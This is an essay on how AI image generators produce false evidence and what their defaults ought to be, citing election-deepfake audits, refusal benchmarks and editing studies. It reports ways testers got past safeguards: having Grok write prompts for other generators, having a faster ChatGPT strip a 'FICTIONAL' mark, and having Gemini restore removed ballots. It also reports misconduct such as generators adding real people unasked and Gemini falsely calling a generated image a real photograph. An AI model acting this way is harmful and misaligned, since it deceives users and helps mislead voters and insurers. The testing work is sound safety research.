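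Half of the responses got a detail wrong or included a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that bribing a single worker could rig an election, but it also said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

Norden said that his team first asked the chatbots how to make false election material as convincing as possible, and all of them helped. The team then asked for 100 image prompts that would work in any generator. Most chatbots refused to help spread deceptive material. Grok warned that some of the pictures could lead to unrest but wrote the prompts anyway. Every image tool the team tried produced at least a fair number of deceptive pictures from Grok's prompts. The other chatbots' refusals therefore did very little to prevent deceptive pictures, because a prompt that one chatbot writes works just as well in another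 company's generator.

The generated images included a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The tools often added convincing details that nobody had requested, such as official seals and real officials.

The team repeated the image tests in October, shortly before the midterm elections. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that, of the six generators, only OpenAI's showed real safety improvements. ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the spring, but in October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

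Two companies had made deception easier. Google's Gemini produced more realistic pictures than in the spring, without the visible watermark. Meta AI made a fake draft of a presidential order restricting mail voting, with some garbled text, after refusing to make one in April. EconoTimes reports that the other tools changed little.

These tests show that the tools can produce convincing false election pictures, and that companies can make this easier or harder within months. They are less useful for estimating how often an ordinary request succeeds, because the researchers had asked for prompts that would be convincing. Other testers have measured that rate more directly.

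### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and catalogues false claims, tests image generators on claims that people are already spreading. *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster and Rubinson, August 2024) reported that Grok made pictures for 16 of 20 such claims, Midjourney for nine, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for two.

The list of prompts suggests that the filters of the time responded to politicians' names and shocking content. DALL-E 3 refused to show Trump asleep at a party convention, and all three generators refused to show Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, wearing a Nazi symbol. Yet all three drew health officials swabbing airline passengers for a mysterious disease at LaGuardia Airport. That prompt names no politician and describes nothing shocking, but the picture could start a panic more easily than one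 of a sleeping candidate.

In December 2025, Chomnalez and Rubinson asked Google's new Nano Banana Pro for images supporting 30 false claims, five each on health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, well-known brands and Russian influence operations. It produced a convincing image for every claim on the first attempt. In three cases it also added details that made the hoax stronger. When asked for an MSNBC broadcast about a supposed assassination threat, it showed one of the channel's real presenters. When asked for a rude post by the head of a restaurant chain, it added her name, which wasn't in the prompt.

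The latest test is less favourable to OpenAI than the Brennan Center's October results. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the company's new generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates 80 per cent of the time. The two findings can both be true, because the Brennan Center's prompts were about fraud in the voting process and NewsGuard's were about candidates. OpenAI may have tightened only one of the two filters.

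Small sets of prompts chosen by hand give only a rough idea of a generator's behaviour. If a generator refused a share r of all such requests, the chance of seeing no refusal in 30 attempts would be

(1 − r)³⁰

If Nano Banana Pro had refused one such request in ten on average, it would still have complied with all 30 about 4 per cent of the time. Its score of 30 out of 30 is therefore good evidence that its refusal rate was below about one in ten, but it doesn't show that the rate was zero. In a set of 20 requests, one different answer changes the result by five percentage points.

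The choice of claims matters more. NewsGuard picked false claims that a picture could plausibly support, but it used different claims each time, so DALL-E 3's 10 per cent in 2024 can't be compared directly with its successor's 80 per cent in 2026. Still, other evidence suggests that OpenAI became more permissive. In 2024 DALL-E 3 rejected requests that named public figures. When researchers from Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT's 2025 generator for pictures of 15 well-known people at a protest, it allowed about half of them, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The magazine notes that OpenAI had loosened its restrictions earlier that year.

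### Generators that draw claims they know to be false

In October 2026, Ye, Li and colleagues published a much larger test in *False Claims, Credible Images*. They collected 1,000 false claims on subjects from elections and disasters to health and the economy. A language model wrote most of the candidates, and five people checked that each was specific, plausible and definitely false. The researchers then wrote a plain request for each claim in each of ten formats, including a newspaper page, a television news screen, an official document and a documentary photograph. They sent the resulting 10,000 requests to four commercial generators.

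They also asked each model, separately, whether the claims were true.

| Generator | Claims recognised as false | Requests that produced a picture of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77.0% |
| Google's Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.8% |
| xAI's Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58.4% | 89.4% |
| ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 73.2% |

When asked, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false, so every picture they successfully produced showed something the model could have identified as untrue. They also identified the vast majority of the researchers' true control statements as true, so they were not simply calling everything false. The Brennan Center had found much the same mismatch between chatbots' answers and image tools' pictures.

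Some of the remaining requests failed because the picture didn't show the claim properly, not because the model refused. Nano Banana 2's lower figure may therefore be partly due to poor drawing as well as refusals.

In OpenAI's own tests, about one political prompt in a hundred produced an unsafe picture. The contrast with Ye and colleagues' results probably comes mainly from what each group counted as a failure. OpenAI counted pictures that broke its policy, while Ye and colleagues counted pictures that faithfully presented a false claim as evidence. A newspaper page with an invented unemployment figure would fail Ye and colleagues' test but could easily pass OpenAI's, since it contains no violence, no nudity and perhaps no real person.

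Ye and colleagues propose that generators check a claim before drawing it. This would help with claims about public events, which a model often already knows about or can look up. It would not help with most pictures that people use in private disputes, and it would block some honest requests, such as a teacher asking for an obviously false front page to use in a lesson.

### How long each kind of response lasts

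In these tests the generators responded in roughly five ways, and a determined user could undo some of them much more easily than others.

Most often, the generator made the picture. The only remaining safeguard is then a label or hidden mark, if the picture has one. A generator that complies fully can also produce more than the user asked for, as the seals and the presenter's face show.

Outright refusal gives the user no image to edit, but it applies only to that company's product and only until the company changes its filters. Meta AI refused in April but no longer did by October. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, sent prompts about the candidates to three platforms every week for three months. Almost no prompt was refused every week. Stability AI allowed nearly all the requests until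 two weeks before the vote, when it suddenly began blocking most pictures of people on the presidential tickets. The block could not remove pictures that people had made earlier in the campaign.

Some responses add a warning. In the spring, a slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo reporting a cover-up of election fraud. It offered instead to mark the memo "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" and attribute it to a "Department of Hypothetical Security". The researchers accepted, then asked it to remove the mark. The slower version refused, but the faster version removed it and restored the department's real name. OpenAI has since closed this gap within its own product, so that the faster version draws a cartoon and the slower one refuses. However, it does not control other companies' editing tools, and a user can still remove a mark with any tool that will comply.

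A cartoon style lasts longer because it runs through the whole picture, so nobody can crop it out. A cartoon of a government memo won't pass for a scan of one. A user could still ask another generator for a realistic version, but that generator would have to accept the request the first one refused.

The weakest of these responses removes one incriminating detail and leaves the rest. When the Brennan researchers asked a tool from the video and image company Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then gave the picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did. Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better.

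Even the unaltered Runway picture might have been enough for a hoax. Someone could post it with a caption saying the envelopes contained ballots, and few viewers would zoom in to check. OpenAI's system for DALL-E 3 made a similar substitution in 2024, when it rewrote some prompts to remove elected officials' names before they reached the generator. Such a substitution works better for a face than for an envelope, because viewers would notice that the man at the podium wasn't the president.

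When a tool alters a picture without saying so, honest users may also not know that anything has changed. A newspaper illustrator might assume that the tool had misread the prompt and try again with a more explicit one, while someone planning a hoax would learn which detail to add back. By contrast, when DALL-E 3 declined to draw Trump at a rally, it told the user and offered an unnamed politician instead.

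### Receipts, damage and research figures

Most tests focus on politics, but people use pictures as evidence in many other settings. *Can You Trust What You See?* tested viewers and detectors, not filters, but its method gives some idea of what generators allow. Its prompts ruled out cartoons and other stylised pictures, and the six generators still produced all 1,200 evidence-style photographs. A request for a photograph of mouldy strawberries contains no sign of fraud, which gives a filter that checks prompts no basis for blocking it.

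Accountants are already preparing for generated paperwork. Wu and colleagues cite March 2026 guidance from the ICAEW, a British professional body, on how to spot a fake invoice made with AI.

The situation for scientific images seems similar. Researchers used ChatGPT to make the false western blots, X-rays and pictures of nonexistent nanomaterials with which they tested human experts and detectors. Those studies weren't designed to measure refusals, so they show only that someone can get such pictures, not how often a generator refuses. Filtering these requests would also be difficult, because a lecturer might want a made-up blot to teach students what a loading control looks like.

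Requests that state a harmful purpose should be easier to stop. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generators do stop them, using 669 prompts for pictures that could help someone do harm even if they looked innocuous. One of the five groups covers fabricated evidence, credentials and records, and the subjects include financial fraud and forged identity documents. At least four of five human reviewers had to agree that each request had a clear harmful objective.

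Across 11 generators, the average refusal rate was 2.45 per cent. GPT Image 2 refused most often, rejecting 36 of the 669 requests (5.38 per cent), but it also made the most dangerous pictures when it complied. Three AI judges rated how fully the pictures realised the harmful purpose, and GPT Image 2 averaged 4.93 out of 5. Alibaba's Wan 2.7 Image refused only three requests and averaged 3.68. Wan's pictures were apparently less dangerous in large part because the model draws less well, and that safeguard will disappear as it improves. These figures cover all five groups of prompts, so the refusal rate for forged evidence alone could differ.

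Standard safety filters would not have caught most of these pictures. Zhu and colleagues ran five existing filters on 500 harmful pictures. Given only the picture, the best filter caught 44 per cent and the worst 1.6 per cent. The researchers got much better results by asking a general-purpose model a series of specific questions, such as whether the picture contained harmful content and whether its design supported the harm. With GPT-5.4, this method caught 90.8 per cent and flagged none of 200 harmless pictures in the same formats. An output check can therefore recognise many forged documents if its developers tell it what to look for, but it would still miss a forged receipt that looks like an ordinary one.

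### Edits that change more than the user asked

A user can also get a false record without asking for one, as the police in Westbrook, Maine, did when they added a patch to their evidence photograph. Research suggests that unrequested changes are a common weakness of editing models.

*Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) subtracted edited pictures from their originals to find every changed pixel, much as World Press Photo's analysts do with contest entries. In its examples, an editing model from Alibaba noticeably changed the appearance of a fox and a woman, although the instructions concerned neither. A version that confined the edit to the relevant area kept more of the original and followed the instructions about as well.

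Small unrequested changes build up when people edit the same picture repeatedly. Earlier tests used at most five edits, too few for this drift to become obvious, so *ACEdit* (2026) used ten. Each series included one or two objects that no instruction mentioned, so any change to them was the model's own. After ten edits, pictures from the unmodified model scored 3.03 out of 5 for preserving what should not have changed, while those from the paper's improved method scored 3.85. *ACEdit* also checked that the model had made the requested edits, because a model that did nothing would otherwise get a perfect score.

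OpenAI says that ChatGPT Images 2.5 edits more consistently and keeps more of the original details, but the model's system card gives no measurements to support this. The card's safety checks look for policy violations, and an altered label on an evidence bag is not one. A café owner whose café really did flood might ask a generator to straighten a photo, brighten the doorway and remove a passer-by's face, and could end up sending the insurer a photo in which the waterline has moved.

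## How image generators should behave by default

A café owner asks a generator to brighten a photograph, and it also shifts the waterline. If the owner unknowingly sends that picture to the insurer, the owner has broken a rule that photographers and scientists share. The software could have prevented this, because it had the original photograph and nobody had asked it to change the water. Other requests are harder. If neither the user nor the company that built the product has specified how to handle them, the right default depends partly on which of the older rules software can follow.

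### The rules the three communities share

The codes in news, science and forensic work differ in detail but have four rules in common:

- People who offer an image as a record leave its content alone.
- They keep the original and disclose what they did to it.
- When they show something that only may have happened, they make that unmistakable.
- They judge an image by what someone uses it for, not by the technique that made it.

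Keeping the original matters most because it allows a community to relax its ban on changing content. Forensic examiners may filter a cloth's weave out of a fingerprint photograph because the other side can ask for the unfiltered file. News photographers may not remove even a tree trunk, since newspaper readers can't ask for the camera file.

Judging images by their use explains some decisions that otherwise look inconsistent. A federal court treats the same simulation as evidence or as an illustrative aid, depending on how the lawyer wants to use it. Elsevier accepts AI noise removal as part of an experiment but not to tidy the figure afterwards.

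### What changes when software makes the picture

Professional codes work partly because members have something to lose. The Associated Press could stop working with Narciso Contreras, but a user banned from an image generator can open another account. Contest organisers can demand the camera's file, whereas a generator has only what the user uploads, which someone may already have altered. A photographer usually knows which newspaper will run a picture, but a generator has only a sentence and perhaps a photograph to work from, and it can't correct a caption that someone adds later.

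Developers also have to consider scale. If a service handled ten million requests a day and wrongly refused one in a hundred, it would wrongly refuse 100,000 requests every day. Many would come from people who never intended to present the picture as a record of real events. News codes bind people who do present pictures that way, and it would make no sense to apply the same rules to someone adding a party hat to a photograph of her nephew.

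A photographer is also a poor comparison because the photographer was at the scene. A generator is closer to Randy Matzkanin's company, which animated the shooting in *Commonwealth v. Serge* for the prosecution. His animators had not witnessed the shooting and made a picture to support someone else's account. Developers could copy much of their restraint. But Matzkanin knew that his client would show the animation to a jury, and a generator seldom has information about how its images will be used, so the rule about judging by use is the hardest of the four to apply to generators.

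### Who makes the claim

On one view, only the person who publishes a picture asserts anything. Emanuel Viebahn's account of lying supports this, since it holds that whether someone lies with a picture depends on what they commit themselves to by presenting it. Someone who asks a generator for a picture of a flooded street and gets one has not been told anything false.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, makes a similar distinction. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both sides know does not directly express the speaker's own view, such as a persuasive essay written at a user's request. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions. By inference, a picture made at a user's request is performative, but what the model tells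 the user about the picture is sincere. Gemini made a false sincere assertion when it described a generated golf outing as a real photograph from Florida with a cartoon mascot added. A chatbot would do the same if it said it had "brightened" a photograph when it had also redrawn a street sign.

An image generator can help someone deceive others without lying itself. Anthropic treats whether Claude should give such help as a matter of avoiding harm, separate from Claude's own honesty. It regards harm that a model causes directly as generally worse than harm that someone else freely commits with the model's help. Its example compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The teacher is less culpable but may still have acted wrongly. Anthropic also wants Claude not to produce deceptive artifacts. Its examples are essays, code and summaries,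 so extending this to pictures is another inference, though a natural one.

There is therefore a good deal of support for a second view, that the maker of a convincing false record shares responsibility for it. The maker's share is larger for a picture with few honest uses, such as a realistic scan of a government memo with a real official's signature, than for one with many, such as a flooded street. It also depends on who thought of the details, because Anthropic holds a model to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. The user who requested a hoax broadcast from Nano Banana Pro was responsible for the hoax, but the generator added the real presenter's face without being asked, and Google should answer for that.

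Others would put the duty on platforms, which can see the caption and how far a picture has spread. Many platforms have accepted some of this duty. An analysis of 40 social media platforms, cited by Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, found that more than two-thirds had policies that explicitly addressed AI-generated content. But some networks have no central company that could apply a label everywhere. Mastodon consists of independently run servers that set their own rules, and Bluesky lets people choose between moderation services.

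Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed 20 people who used one or both of these networks about seven possible uses of generative AI, including making an image to accompany a post. Participants' support depended on how the technology worked, how it was introduced and what people used it for. The sample was a small group of volunteers, but their answers suggest that a platform rule based only on whether AI made a picture would miss much of what users care about. Platform rules also can't help people who receive pictures outside the platform, such as an insurer who gets one by email.

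Whoever publishes a lie should carry most of the blame, because they choose the claim and usually know whether it is true. But the developer decides how much a picture looks like a photograph and what the software adds without being asked, so defaults should address these choices.

### What OpenAI's principles imply, and the charge of paternalism

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models that, by default, they should not mislead users, developers or third parties, which would include insurers, either by saying something untrue or by withholding something important. But an explicit instruction could override this rule. In one example, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the approved reply supplies them. OpenAI relied on its usage policies to address people using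 such outputs to mislead others. Like Anthropic, it therefore seems to have dealt with false records that a user openly requests mainly through rules about harm.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms. For images, honesty would require an editing model to tell the user that it had redrawn a sign, and care would require it to follow journals' rules when it makes a figure for a paper, though both requirements are inferred from general values.

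The new version also expands the guidance on side effects. If a model moves a waterline while brightening a doorway, that is a side effect in the ordinary sense. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that users can now explicitly override this guidance. He also describes a new rule that models should not delegate to get around a restriction. On a natural reading, a chatbot that may not make a false record also should not do what Grok did for the Brennan Center's researchers, which was to write the prompt for another company's generator.

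One objection to strict defaults is that the company is deciding what is good for its users. OpenAI shares this worry, and says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The revised Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Yet *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also asks models to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, and few people who ask for a picture explain what it is for.

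A default that users can change avoids most of the paternalism. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules work this way, with firm limits only where people need protection. A user who gets a drawing but wanted a realistic picture can ask for one without proving anything. But someone who wants to deceive people can ask too, which raises the question of what the default achieves.

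Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message and choosing the response that works best as a policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a picture of a recent flood in a named town, 20 of them intend to deceive, and the generator gives everyone a photorealistic picture. If 5 per cent of the 980 honest users' pictures later circulate without their captions, they add 49 accidental false records to the 20 deliberate ones.

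Suppose the generator makes a drawing by default, and 100 of the honest users and ten of the deceivers then obtain a realistic version. At the same rate of accidents, five accidental false records and ten deliberate ones remain. The default cuts the total from 69 to 15, and 44 of the 54 false records it prevents would have been accidental. These numbers are invented, but they show that a changeable default can be worth having even if it stops few liars, because it mainly protects honest people from accidents. If 900 of the honest users had wanted realism, 45 accidents would have remained, and the default would have inconvenienced most users while preventing little. Developers can count how often people ask again and drop a default that nearly everyone rejects.

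### Defaults for six requests

The table gives a recommended default for each of six requests.

| Request | Default | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented scene of a named real event | An obvious drawing | A film or lesson that needs realism; an event from before photography |
| A "what if" scene | The condition written inside the frame, and a drawing if the scene could pass for news | A scene that nobody could take for a real one |
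| An edit to a supplied photograph | The requested change and no other, with a note of what changed | Use of the photograph as evidence |
| Sharpening blurred footage | Ordinary sharpening that leaves unreadable details unreadable | A family film; police work on leads |
| A research figure | Charts plotted from data and labelled diagrams, but no realistic data images | Research or training on forgeries |
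| A reconstruction from testimony | Questions first, then a plain drawing with gaps | A drama that discloses its inventions |

### An invented scene of a real event

Suppose someone asks for a picture of rescuers carrying a child through the floodwater in Nepal on 26 August 2026. The flood happened, so a filter that checks claims against the news would not flag the request, even though no camera recorded the child in the picture.

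An unlabelled photorealistic picture of an invented scene becomes a false record as soon as someone reposts it without explanation. A note in the chat doesn't help, since the user already knows the scene is invented and later viewers never see the note. More of those viewers will see a label inside the frame, and nearly all of them will notice a drawn style, so a drawing is the better default. The generator should also leave out real shop signs and official badges that the user didn't request. Wu and colleagues point out that accurate details can make an invented event harder to recognise as false.

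The generator should tell the user that it has chosen a drawing and explain how to get something else. Anthropic wants Claude to say so when it won't do part of a task, rather than pass off a weaker result as its best. Runway's tool would not meet that standard if it replaced ballots with ordinary mail without telling the user.

A drawing can still mislead, because viewers can see that it isn't a photograph but not whether the scene happened. In courts that ban cameras, newspapers rely on artists who sketch the trial from inside the room, so a generated pastel of a witness in tears could pass for an eyewitness record. The generator should avoid courtroom sketch styles for real trials. It should also refuse to show a named private citizen committing an unproven crime, even as a cartoon, unless the context makes it plain that nobody will take the picture as an accusation. Politicians are different,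 because exaggerated caricature of them is an old and valuable kind of satire.

This default hinders people who need realism for honest reasons. A director planning a film about the flood should be able to say so and get photorealistic frames with a small label. The generator can't verify the explanation, but it can reasonably act on it. Anthropic notes that someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm. Questioning every user about their plans would be worse, because it would annoy honest users and do little to stop liars, who would have an answer ready.

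The default should also depend on how recent the event is. During an emergency, the generator should produce only drawings of it, whatever reason the user gives, because a false picture of damage can stop trains or send rescuers to the wrong place. A director who wants a photorealistic picture can wait a few weeks. Generators that search the web could check whether an event is recent. The Battle of Hastings in 1066 doesn't require this caution. A photorealistic picture of it may get the armour wrong, but few viewers will mistake it for a photograph.

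### A "what if" scene

A town engineer wants to show residents the bridge in the worst flood her calculations allow. If the image generator refused, residents would lose a useful warning, and Anthropic is right that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

For this request, a drawn style is less informative than words. A watercolour of a flooded bridge might show last winter's flood, next winter's or an imaginary one, and viewers need to know which. The generator should therefore write the condition inside the frame, for example "Possible flood, one metre above the parapet". If the user hasn't given a condition, the generator has good reason to ask for one, because the answer improves both the picture and the label. When the scene could pass for news, as a flood in a real town could, the generator should also use a drawn style unless the user asks for realism. A city on Mars can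 be photorealistic and needs no label.

People can remove a label, but they have to do it deliberately, and most who share a picture have no reason to. If the café owner sent the insurer the engineer's picture with the label painted over, he could hardly claim to have misunderstood what it showed. Even for honest users, the label spoils the look of a slide and may be too small to read on a phone. A company that makes planning software could put the condition in a border around the picture, where it can be larger without covering the river.

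### An edit to a supplied photograph

When a user asks for a photograph to be straightened or brightened, an image generator should by default make only that change and leave everything else as the camera recorded it. Most of the remedies described so far don't suit these edits. Someone straightening a holiday photograph doesn't want it turned into a watercolour, and a visible AI label on every brightened picture would cast doubt on genuine photographs.

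For a tonal adjustment, the model can call an ordinary editing program instead of redrawing the picture. To remove a passer-by, it has to generate new pixels, but the software can confine them with a mask. The mask, m, has a value of 1 where the user wanted a change and 0 everywhere else, and the software calculates each pixel of the result as

final = m × edited + (1 − m) × original

Suppose a pixel on the waterline has a brightness of 90 in the original and 130 in the model's version. The pixel lies outside the mask, so m is 0 and the result keeps the 90. If the user also wants the photograph straightened, the software should rotate it first and treat the rotated version as the original, because rotation moves every pixel. The mask also accurately records which area the software replaced, so the software can report this to the user and store it in the file's history.

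This method sometimes produces an uglier picture. If the passer-by's reflection on the wet pavement lies outside the mask, it will remain, and a sharp mask edge can leave a visible seam. Software can soften the seam by using mask values between 0 and 1 near the edge. Before removing the reflection, the software should show the user the larger area it would have to redraw.

If the user mentions an insurer, a court, a newspaper or a journal, the generator should limit itself to tonal adjustments and advise the user to keep the original and send it with the edited version. The same advice makes sense when a photograph shows an injury, a receipt or damaged goods, even if the user hasn't mentioned a purpose. If an edit would change what such a photograph proves, for example by adding a bruise, the generator should ask what the picture is for. A make-up artist can answer in a few words and get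 a labelled result. If the user wants to use the picture to accuse a neighbour, the generator should refuse.

These checks have to cover the whole conversation, because someone can forge a receipt by removing a crease, then matching the font, then changing one digit. For this reason, Wu and colleagues recommend that security tests cover sequences of edits.

### Sharpening blurred footage

A café customer uploads a dim clip of a van that hit her car and asks for a readable number plate. In one example from Masud and colleagues, generative zoom turned an R and an M on a plate into an A and an N, and made an 8 look like a B. If the software did this to her clip without telling her, she might report an innocent driver. A warning in the frame would help, but people would still see a clear, wrong character beside it.

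The generator should enlarge the clip with an ordinary method, leave the unclear characters unclear, and list the possible readings in its reply. The blur then shows viewers what not to treat as evidence, as a drawn style does elsewhere. If the user wants the rest of the picture enhanced, the software could mark the affected pixels. Masud and colleagues describe earlier work by Punnappurath and colleagues in which a camera saves a map with each photograph, showing which pixels a model may have invented. A viewing program could tint those areas, so people would know to distrust the plate but not the shopfront. The map doesn't record the original pixels, so the user still needs the original clip.

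These precautions would frustrate someone restoring a film of their late grandmother. For that request, the generator should sharpen the face but mention that the likeness may change. In another of Masud and colleagues' examples, enlargement altered the direction of a person's gaze and the shape of the mouth and teeth, changes a grandchild might mind very much.

A generator can't always distinguish a family film from possible evidence, though number plates, time stamps and strangers seen from above are good clues. When in doubt, it should treat a clip as possible evidence, because wrongly doing so only makes a family submit a second request, while police may visit a stranger if it mistakes evidence for a family film.

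The drawback is that some correct guesses will never reach an investigator. A developer building a product for police could allow generated guesses as leads, as long as the product shows several alternatives beside the original frame.

### A research figure

If a scientist asks for a chart, a language model should write code that plots the scientist's numbers, so that anyone can rerun the code. An image generator can help with a diagram of a signalling pathway, but in the usual textbook style, an arrow that points the wrong way looks as authoritative as a correct one. The most useful disclosure is a written list of the relationships the diagram shows, such as "protein A blocks protein B", which the scientist can check line by line.

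If asked for a realistic western blot from an experiment that nobody ran, the generator should decline and offer a schematic blot with plain drawn bands, marked inside the frame as an illustration. Publishers' rules against generated data support this default, as does OpenAI's commitment to professional norms if it extends to images. Asking about the purpose would help little, because a forger can also say the image is for teaching.

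Teaching would not lose much, because a lecturer can explain a loading control with drawn bands. People who train journal editors to spot forgeries and researchers who test detectors do need realistic bands. A trainer could explain forgeries using blots with a label across the lanes, but testing people or software requires unmarked images. Developers could supply unmarked images through a separate service to researchers who agree to keep a record of them.

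A paper mill can avoid every one of these defaults by downloading a model. Alibaba released Qwen-Image 2.1 with its weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), so people can run it on their own computers without a hosted service moderating their requests. According to Wu and colleagues, the model can edit selected parts of a picture and accepts up to ten reference images. Developers of such models can build sensible defaults into the software they release, but users can remove them.

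This objection refutes any claim that defaults will stop organised fraud, but it is a less convincing reason to abandon them, because many people who misuse an image are not organised. A doctoral student with a failed experiment might ask a chatbot for "a cleaner version" of a blot without deciding to commit fraud, and a refusal with an explanation could be enough to stop them. When defaults don't prevent misuse, the people who receive the pictures need to check them against something else. Wu and colleagues give the example of an accounting team, which should look for a payment in the transaction records instead of trusting a screenshot of it.

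### A reconstruction from testimony

Suppose a former prisoner describes a cell and asks for a picture of it. Questions from the model are more useful here than for any other request, because the answers supply the picture's content. The model should ask "What do you remember about the door?" rather than "Was the door made of steel?", which might suggest an answer.

A photorealistic cell would be the worst response, with or without a label. It would show the witness rust, light and stains they never described. Edited pictures have led people to remember events that never took place, so the image could change what the witness says in the next interview. The model should help the witness write down a complete account before showing any picture.

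It should then produce a plain plan that shows which positions are uncertain and leaves gaps for what the witness doesn't remember. Each part of the plan should cite the sentence in the account that supports it. A language model can do this better than an image generator by writing instructions for a drawing or 3D program. The program adds only the objects specified, so the witness can correct a wall without the rest of the room changing.

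A plan like this will move people less than a convincing photograph would, and a human rights group may reasonably want something stronger for a campaign. It could ask for an expressive drawing once the testimony is on file, and publish the plan separately. A director dramatising the prisoner's story could have realistic images, as long as the film discloses that they are invented. Refusing to draw anything would protect the account from contamination, but it would leave survivors of places no camera could enter with no picture at all. If the case comes to trial, an expert should check the plan against the testimony and be ready to answer questions about details such as the position of the door, because the other side can't cross-examine the software.
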